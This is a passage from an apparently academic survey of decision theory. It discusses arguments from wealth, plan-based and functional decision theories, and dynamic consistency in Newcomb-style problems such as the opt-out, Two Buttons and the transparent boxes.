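Ahmed's complaint about Wells doesn't apply to this game. All Choosers would announce Up after heads, and they know that Demon knows this. When the coin lands tails, an evidential Chooser and a follower of Gallow's theory have the same beliefs about everything except the choice they are about to make.

The game does not favor causal theories in general, either. Causal theories that use EDT to choose between ratifiable acts also recommend Down, so their followers average 42. If a causal theory permits either act, its followers' average depends on which act they choose.

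### Changing the number that nobody consults

Weatherson criticizes the argument from wealth by showing how little it depends on the quality of a theory's advice. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false or that Gallow's theory is true. If the payoff of 400 is changed to x, Up is still the only sensible announcement after heads, as long as x is above zero. The choice after tails doesn't involve x, so both theories' recommendations stay the same. Followers of EDT still average 42, while followers of Gallow's theory now average (108 + x) / 4.

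| Payoff for "Up" after heads when Demon guesses tails | EDT | Gallow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42 | 127 |
| 100 | 42 | 52 |
| 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 42 | 32 |

Below 60, the evidential Chooser is the richer of the two, so an argument from wealth would support EDT. But neither theory's advice has changed, and the only number that has changed is one that neither theory uses where they disagree.

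The same number determines which Chooser would pay to commit itself in advance. Suppose Chooser could buy a commitment before Demon made his prediction. When the number is 400, an evidential Chooser would pay up to 85 to commit to announcing Up after tails. When it is 20, a follower of Gallow's theory would pay up to 10 to commit to announcing Down. Each would pay to avoid a choice that its own theory will recommend once the coin has landed.

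An evidentialist could defend the argument from wealth by comparing only Choosers who have seen the coin land tails. Among them, evidential Choosers average 44 and followers of Gallow's theory average 34, whatever x is. Ahmed answers the objections from transparent boxes and from the Yankees in this way, counting a return as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the information it has when it chooses. Schwarz replies that this makes the argument circular, because ranking acts by the return an agent can expect on its information, using ordinary conditional probabilities, is the same as applying EDT's formula. Two-boxers never accepted that formula, so it can't persuade them.

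Schwarz argues that all arguments from wealth have this problem, because they assume that the people they compare faced the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT can order from a five-star menu, while those who endorse EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take that as evidence for CDT.

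Defenders of the two theories disagree about what makes two choices the same. Ahmed groups agents by their information, while Schwarz groups them by the facts outside their control, including what is in the opaque box. By Schwarz's standard, two-boxers always do $1,000 better. He admits that he can't justify this standard without assuming something that one-boxers reject, but he thinks they can't justify theirs without a similar assumption. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops a causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth that agents create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have, but one-boxers are unlikely to find that measure neutral either.

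Weatherson draws a narrower conclusion than Schwarz. He holds that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from wealth, because they evaluate each choice by the outcomes still open at that point, while the argument requires evaluating a theory by how well an agent would have done by adopting it from the start. In his game, the two tests give different results whenever x is above 60. He leaves open whether people who reject the first test and evaluate whole strategies can use the argument.

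## Whether to judge single acts or whole plans

Anyone who evaluates whole strategies has to ask whether an agent could carry out the strategy it would choose. Schwarz distinguishes between choosable and implementable plans. A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice in a single decision among complete plans. It is implementable if, at each stage, the agent could rationally choose the act that the plan specifies. On some versions of CDT, a plan can be choosable without being implementable.

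### A coin in Newcomb Insurance

In Newcomb Insurance, the agent takes one box or both and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. Schwarz adds a fair coin, which the agent may toss to decide between one box and both. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice, including a choice to toss, but can't foresee how the coin will land. After foreseeing a toss, the predictor is equally likely to predict one-boxing or two-boxing. The last two rows average over the two ways the coin can land.

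| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against the predictor | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet on the predictor | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet against the predictor | $125 | $25 |

If the agent controls both choices at once, the last plan is the only one it can settle on. As in the version without a coin, it can't settle on any of the first four. An agent that is confident it will toss the coin thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Betting against the predictor is then worth $75, and no other plan is worth more.

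Now suppose the agent makes the two choices separately. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, which selects the best stable state, the agent takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. So it doesn't carry out the plan it would have chosen at the start, and it ends up $50 richer on average than if it had controlled both choices. Schwarz says an agent able to bind its later choice should not do so.

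His explanation is that the extra control is bad news about the opaque box. If the box is full, tossing and betting against the predictor is worth $125, the same as taking one box and betting on the predictor. If the box is empty, the first option is worth $100 more. So whether the box is full or empty, controlling both acts never leaves the agent worse off. But an agent with that control can't settle on one-boxing, so its box is full only half the time.

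EDT recommends the same acts here whether it is applied to single acts or whole plans. It values the plan of taking one box and betting on the predictor at $125, more than any other plan, and recommends each of those acts when its turn comes. Permissive CDT, which allows any ratifiable act, also lets the agent carry out the plan that includes the toss.

### When choosable plans are implementable

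Schwarz's second example is Two Buttons, the earlier problem in which a predictor has foreseen whether the agent will press each of two buttons. It tests a weaker requirement, that if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it should still be choosable after the agent has carried out the first part.

| | Both predicted | Only the first predicted | Only the second predicted | Neither predicted |
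|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press both | $10 | $12 | $10 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $0 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $0 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Press neither | $0 | $15 | $0 | $0 |

Pressing both buttons is the only choosable plan. An agent confident of pressing only the first would rather press neither and get $15. But once the agent has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer an option, and a theory that selects the best stable state then rules out pressing the second, which the plan requires.

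Permissive CDT meets the weaker requirement because a plan that beats all its alternatives also beats those that begin with the same acts, and those are the only alternatives left once the agent has performed these acts. Removing the others can't make the plan unstable, though it can make another plan stable, as happens with the buttons.

To show that a choosable plan is also implementable, Schwarz has to compare single acts as well as whole plans. He considers ideally rational agents whose basic desires don't change and who learn nothing relevant between the stages. Under permissive CDT, he proves that their choosable plans are implementable given two further conditions:

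- Future Determinacy: as backward reasoning assumes, the agent can tell what it would do after each first act.
- Strong Centring: if the agent is certain that it will perform a first act and then certain later acts, it is also certain that performing the first act would lead to those later ones.

Schwarz calls the second condition debatable and doesn't find the first plausible in general. He can replace the first with the requirement that uncertainty about a later choice never makes an earlier act worth more than every way of continuing from it. A helpful counterpart of the Frustrater would violate this requirement. If there were two boxes and the agent tended to pick the full one without knowing which it was, going on to the choice would be worth more than going on to take either particular box.

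He also concludes that, except in such bizarre cases, his preferred theory stops an agent from carrying out a choosable plan only where control over the whole series is bad news about its options. Two Buttons looks like an exception once the agent reasons backward. It foresees that after pressing the first button it would leave the second alone. If it expects to do that, it would do better not to press the first, as long as there is some chance that it would then press neither. If it expects not to press the first, both first acts are worth nothing to it and it has no reason to change its mind. So it leaves with nothing, although control over both buttons would have brought it $10. (This assumes that it would still trust the predictor after pressing the first button.)

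Gallow's three-box case further challenges the result. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow points out that taking a box and paying $60 to swap it is never a choosable plan, because taking the other box from the start is $60 better. Yet after the first choice, CDT requires the swap. Schwarz replies that the agent can't rationally choose any of the plans and must remain undecided. If the agent may use a randomising device instead, the outcome gives it new information between the stages, and Schwarz's proof doesn't cover such cases. He still finds the case worrying because, before learning which box the device has selected, the agent may prefer not to swap, even though it would prefer to swap after learning the selection, whichever box that was.

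### From which moment should the agent judge a plan?

A different response is to require the agent to carry out the plan even if another choice looks better at a later stage. This is a rival to classical decision theory. Pollock argues that choosing plans by their expected value is incompatible with the classical theory, so anyone who defends choosing plans this way must first show that the classical theory is wrong where the two conflict.

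*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) reviews several such proposals. In the simplest, the philosopher David Gauthier proposes that an agent should perform a later act if, at some time, following a plan that includes it maximizes expected utility. But Gauthier doesn't specify the time, and the best plan depends on it. By causal reasoning, the best plan before the prediction is to take one box, because adopting that plan can influence the prediction, while the best plan afterward is to take both.

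Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice does specify a time, which is when the agent actually makes its resolution. An agent that hears about the predictor early enough resolves to take one box and later does so. In the usual story, though, the agent hears about the prediction only when it faces the boxes. It has made no resolution, so the theory recommends the same choice as CDT.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT they call policy-CDT, in which the agent follows the plan that CDT would have committed it to before the first decision in the problem. In their opt-out case, a buyer can pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale of two boxes. Whatever the seller predicted, paying is worse than declining to pay and then buying nothing, so policy-CDT never pays and avoids the certain loss.

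Under policy-CDT, the buyer can handle the opt-out without losing money on average, but only if he evaluates his plans before the seller makes her prediction on Sunday. If he evaluates them on Monday morning, he can no longer influence the prediction, and by the ordinary causal formula at least one plan to buy a box is worth $0.50 or more. He therefore refuses to pay $0.20 to opt out, buys a box on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average. If he evaluates his plans on Saturday, a commitment to buy nothing is worth $0 and a commitment to buy either box is worth −$0.25, so he refuses both the opt-out and the boxes.

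Oesterheld and Conitzer's peppermint example shows how arbitrary the starting point can be. On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. The agent can't bind itself on Thursday, and may at that point think the scan and Newcomb's problem very unlikely. But Thursday's decision is the first in the series and comes before the scan, so policy-CDT recommends taking one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, the first decision is Saturday's, after the scan, so policy-CDT recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, being offered a peppermint raises the agent's expected payoff by $979,000, whether or not the agent eats it.

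In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates separability, the principle that what an agent should do in a situation doesn't depend on which decisions it faced before or might have faced instead. All the plan theories give up separability to some degree, but doing so is a problem in the peppermint case because the earlier decision is unrelated to the later one.

A theory can make the peppermint irrelevant by always evaluating plans from the same early standpoint. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory does this by selecting one strategy to cover every decision problem the agent could face, and judging that strategy by the agent's initial credences, from before it had any evidence. The agent doesn't need to have actually made a resolution beforehand, so the theory can also advise an agent caught by surprise.

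Meacham leaves open whether to evaluate the strategy causally or evidentially, and Greene finds a problem either way. On the evidential reading, the theory gives the wrong answer in medical versions of Newcomb's problem. If a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, for example, the theory implies that the agent should not smoke, although not smoking does nothing to prevent cancer. On the causal reading, the agent needs an initial credence that the prediction still lies in the future. With an almost perfect predictor and the usual amounts of money, one-boxing is the better strategy only if that credence is above about 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence has any definite credence about the date. Even if the agent has one, moving the prediction to an earlier year can change what the theory recommends, and the year seems no more relevant than the peppermint.

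### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, has the agent ask what would follow if its decision function, the rule that turns its situation into a choice, returned one answer rather than another. This question doesn't depend on what the agent could have influenced at any particular time, so FDT avoids the problem of dates. A good predictor's forecast depends on the same function, no matter when the predictor makes the forecast. The agent therefore treats the forecast as varying with its answer, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

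For the same reason, FDT recommends buying nothing in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer's decision function returned "buy B1", the seller would probably have foreseen it and left B1 empty. On Monday the buyer knows that he will decline on Tuesday, so he would gain nothing by paying $0.20. A peppermint on Thursday doesn't change this.

FDT differs from EDT when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and put a million in one box if it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing the million inside. A decision function that selects only that box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, yields an average of $990,010, while one that always selects both yields $11,000. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. According to Schwarz, FDT's defenders argue that we should judge a pattern of behavior by how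 good it is for the agent, and that people with this pattern usually leave with a million.

This requires an unusual kind of supposition. *operationalizing fdt* points out that in ordinary causal reasoning, an agent can't have observed anything downstream of its act, because that lies in the future. In FDT's model, the contents of the transparent box are downstream of the decision function, and the agent is looking at them. To work out what would follow from the answer "take both", it has to set aside the million in front of it. The same thing happens in Derek Parfit's case of a driver who rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town, since he is already in town when he has to decide.

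Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* also acknowledges that if a deterministic function in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both" means supposing something logically impossible. A full statement of FDT needs to explain what would be true in that case, and when two algorithms are similar enough for one's answer to settle the other's. The paper leaves these questions to future work. The intended answer is clear in simple cases, but someone applying FDT to a predictor that only roughly resembles the agent has no rule to follow.

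The other plan theories recommend taking only one transparent box if the agent evaluates its plan early enough, but not otherwise. An agent using the causal formula must evaluate its plan before the prediction, because its plan cannot influence the contents after that. An agent using the evidential formula can wait until just before it looks in the boxes, because its plan is evidence about the contents until it sees them. The table gives the advice for each case. The causal rows also cover Gauthier's proposal and policy-CDT.

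| | Monday's offer to cancel for $0.20 | Tuesday's boxes, if still on sale | A million in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, one act at a time | Pay | Buy one | Take both |
| EDT, one act at a time | Refuse | Buy neither | Take both |
| Causal plan made before the prediction | Refuse | Buy neither | Take one |
| Causal plan made after the prediction | Refuse | Buy one | Take both |
| Evidential plan made before looking | Refuse | Buy neither | Take one |
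| FDT | Refuse | Buy neither | Take one |

### When someone else makes the first choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's other objection is about who makes the plan. Suppose the buyer's wife receives Monday's offer instead of him. The two share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If that theory is CDT, she pays the $0.20, since she knows he would otherwise buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see how policy-CDT should handle this case.

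If a policy covers only one person's acts, the husband's policy consists of a single decision on Tuesday, after the prediction, and he buys a box. His wife foresees this and pays. The couple is again certain to lose money, even though the sums, the beliefs and the sequence of events are the same as before. If a policy may cover both their acts, the couple can avoid the loss, but then the theory evaluates plans that neither of them can choose. It would also need a rule for which people count as one planner. A shared bank account doesn't seem enough, and it is hard to see why being the same person should matter so much to someone who cares only about the money.

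The case is easier for FDT, because the wife knows her husband will decline on Tuesday and she doesn't have to treat his act as part of her own plan.

### Does an old plan give a reason to act?

Many philosophers would object to plan theories even if the starting point were clear. By the time the agent reaches the boxes, its plan has already had any effect it will have on the predictor. Taking only one box now adds nothing to what is inside and costs $1,000. The toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty about drinking the toxin after midnight.

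Bratman (2016) offers a general answer in a series of lectures on planning. He thinks the usefulness of being a planner doesn't by itself explain why a planner should stick to a plan in a particular case. He adds that keeping plans stable is connected with governing oneself over time. This connection supports what he calls a modest conservatism about plans, which may not be strong enough to justify turning down $1,000. It also doesn't apply to someone who never made a plan.

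White (2017) considers what someone should do if he never made a plan. His example is the self-torturer, who repeatedly accepts money for an imperceptible increase in an electric current and ends up in agony. Each increase seems worth the money, but the whole series does not. White argues that the man should be guided by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, even if he never adopted it. Applying this to Newcomb's problem again raises the question of when the outset was.

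Hoefer and colleagues develop their golf comparison by imagining a player with an injured shoulder. Following through after she hits the ball can only hurt her, so she decides always to stop at impact. She then hits one bad shot after another, because a swing that is going to stop early is already bad when the club meets the ball. They think two-boxers make the same mistake. But her shots are bad because of how she swings before impact. A golfer who swung normally and, to her own surprise, managed to stop after impact would lose nothing by stopping. The comparison shows why one shouldn't plan to take both boxes, and a causal theorist can accept that conclusion.

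Greene has a better reply, because he doesn't claim that the old plan is itself a reason. He asks us to imagine testing decisions by experiment, as a pharmacist tests drugs. In one experiment, we vary the act and hold fixed everything the act can't influence. Taking both boxes then always brings $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. In the other, we vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond. Agents whose theory recommends one box then usually get $1 million. On this view, the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, and the objection to plans assumes that we should vary the act. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene argues that standard theories treat the present as special in this way, by privileging the agent's perspective at the time of decision.

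Greene prefers the second experiment because he finds it odd to think of rationality as a handicap. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the more rational one should tend to do better. To keep the test fair, he excludes cases that reward or punish an agent merely for using a particular theory, such as one where a demon kills anyone who uses CDT. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to what the agent is going to do.

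A two-boxer can still agree that it pays to have a one-boxing theory but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Greene also recognises that his argument is limited when the prediction was made before the agent was born, because the agent's decision theory then had no effect on it. In that case, an experiment that varied the prediction would test whatever produced the agent, and Greene doesn't regard that as a test of the agent's rationality.

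The objection to old plans is also weaker in some problems than in others. In the transparent-boxes problem, the agent has seen the million since making its plan, although a resolute agent can reply that the plan already allowed for this. In the opt-out problem, the buyer learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday, so if he had a good reason on Monday for planning to buy nothing, it is hard to see why that reason would no longer hold on Tuesday.

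### Valuing present and future acts alike

In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) attributes Spencer's result in Two Rooms to CDT valuing present and future acts differently. He proposes a version of CDT that values both the same way. This version satisfies Spencer's Guaranteed Principle in that problem, so the agent prefers the room where it could get $40 to the one where it must take $35.

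With Spencer's figures, Room 2 is worth only $26 under standard CDT, because the agent expects the later choice to turn out badly. If the agent instead values the future choice as it would value a present one, each box is worth $50, and the agent enters Room 2.

But if the agent then follows the same valuation, it takes a box instead of the envelope. With these figures it gets $26 on average, which is less than the $35 it gave up. Satisfying the Guaranteed Principle doesn't make this agent richer, because it loses money by being willing to take a box. The same is true in the opt-out case. A buyer who plans on Monday to buy a box avoids the certain loss of $0.20 but loses $0.25 on average.

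Rothfus also shows that an agent that values present and future acts alike can still violate the Guaranteed Principle. For example, in the modified version of Ahmed's Insurance, where the host bets on the predictor for anyone who takes both boxes, an agent with even credences still accepts the certain loss, even if it values the first act and the bet by the same credences. Those credences will change after the first act, and so will its choice of bet.

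### What would make a theory consistent

Rothfus takes dynamic consistency to mean that a rational agent's own attitudes never prevent her from carrying out the plan that was best at the start. In his 2020 dissertation, *The Logic of Planning* (summarised in his *Academic CV*), he argues that whether EDT is dynamically consistent depends on how one interprets the conditionals that make up a plan.

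For example, when the boxes are transparent, learning the conditional "if I see a million, I will take one box" may make the agent more confident that the box is full. At an accuracy of 0.99, that plan is then worth about $990,000 before the agent looks, but the agent abandons it on seeing the money. If the agent instead reads the conditional as giving no evidence about whether the box is full, it plans from the start to take both boxes and sticks to that plan. It is consistent because it never thought the more profitable plan was better.

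Rothfus thinks that CDT gives better advice than EDT about single choices in Newcomb problems, so he must answer Ahmed's charge that CDT is dynamically inconsistent. He proposes a principle called Autonomy, which says that a rational agent takes her acts to be evidence only of what she thinks they cause. He proves that agents who follow CDT and satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent, and shows how to construct inconsistencies from violations of it. Under Autonomy, CDT and EDT assign the same expected values, so the two theories do not differ in practice for fully rational agents.

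Ahmed and Rothfus draw opposite conclusions from the same conflict. Ahmed keeps the correlations that any observer would take into account and rejects CDT, while Rothfus keeps CDT's advice and holds that a fully rational agent wouldn't believe in the correlations.

Rothfus's later paper, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, extends the charge of inconsistency to every decision theory that satisfies the paper's two postulates. The argument uses the assumptions about an agent's beliefs under which the charges against EDT and CDT succeed. Someone who accepts the result has to reject one of the postulates, reject the assumptions about belief, or tolerate some inconsistency.

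If a theory that judges whole plans stays consistent under the same assumptions, it must violate at least one of the postulates. Its supporters therefore can't count consistency as an advantage without also defending that violation.

Autonomy is one way to take the second option, at least for CDT, but it is a demanding principle. Suppose the buyer has watched the seller predict other people's purchases correctly three times out of four. Autonomy requires him to believe that her record is no evidence about the box he is about to choose. If he is as predictable as they were, he will still lose $0.25 on average when he buys, even though he is consistent. The principle also seems to rule out a fully rational agent who knows that someone else has a copy of its program.

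That makes some inconsistency look easier to accept, though more so in some cases than in others. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an evidential agent can use what she has seen in the box to justify changing her plan. The buyer in the opt-out has no such justification, because he pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid a decision when declining on Tuesday would do just as well.
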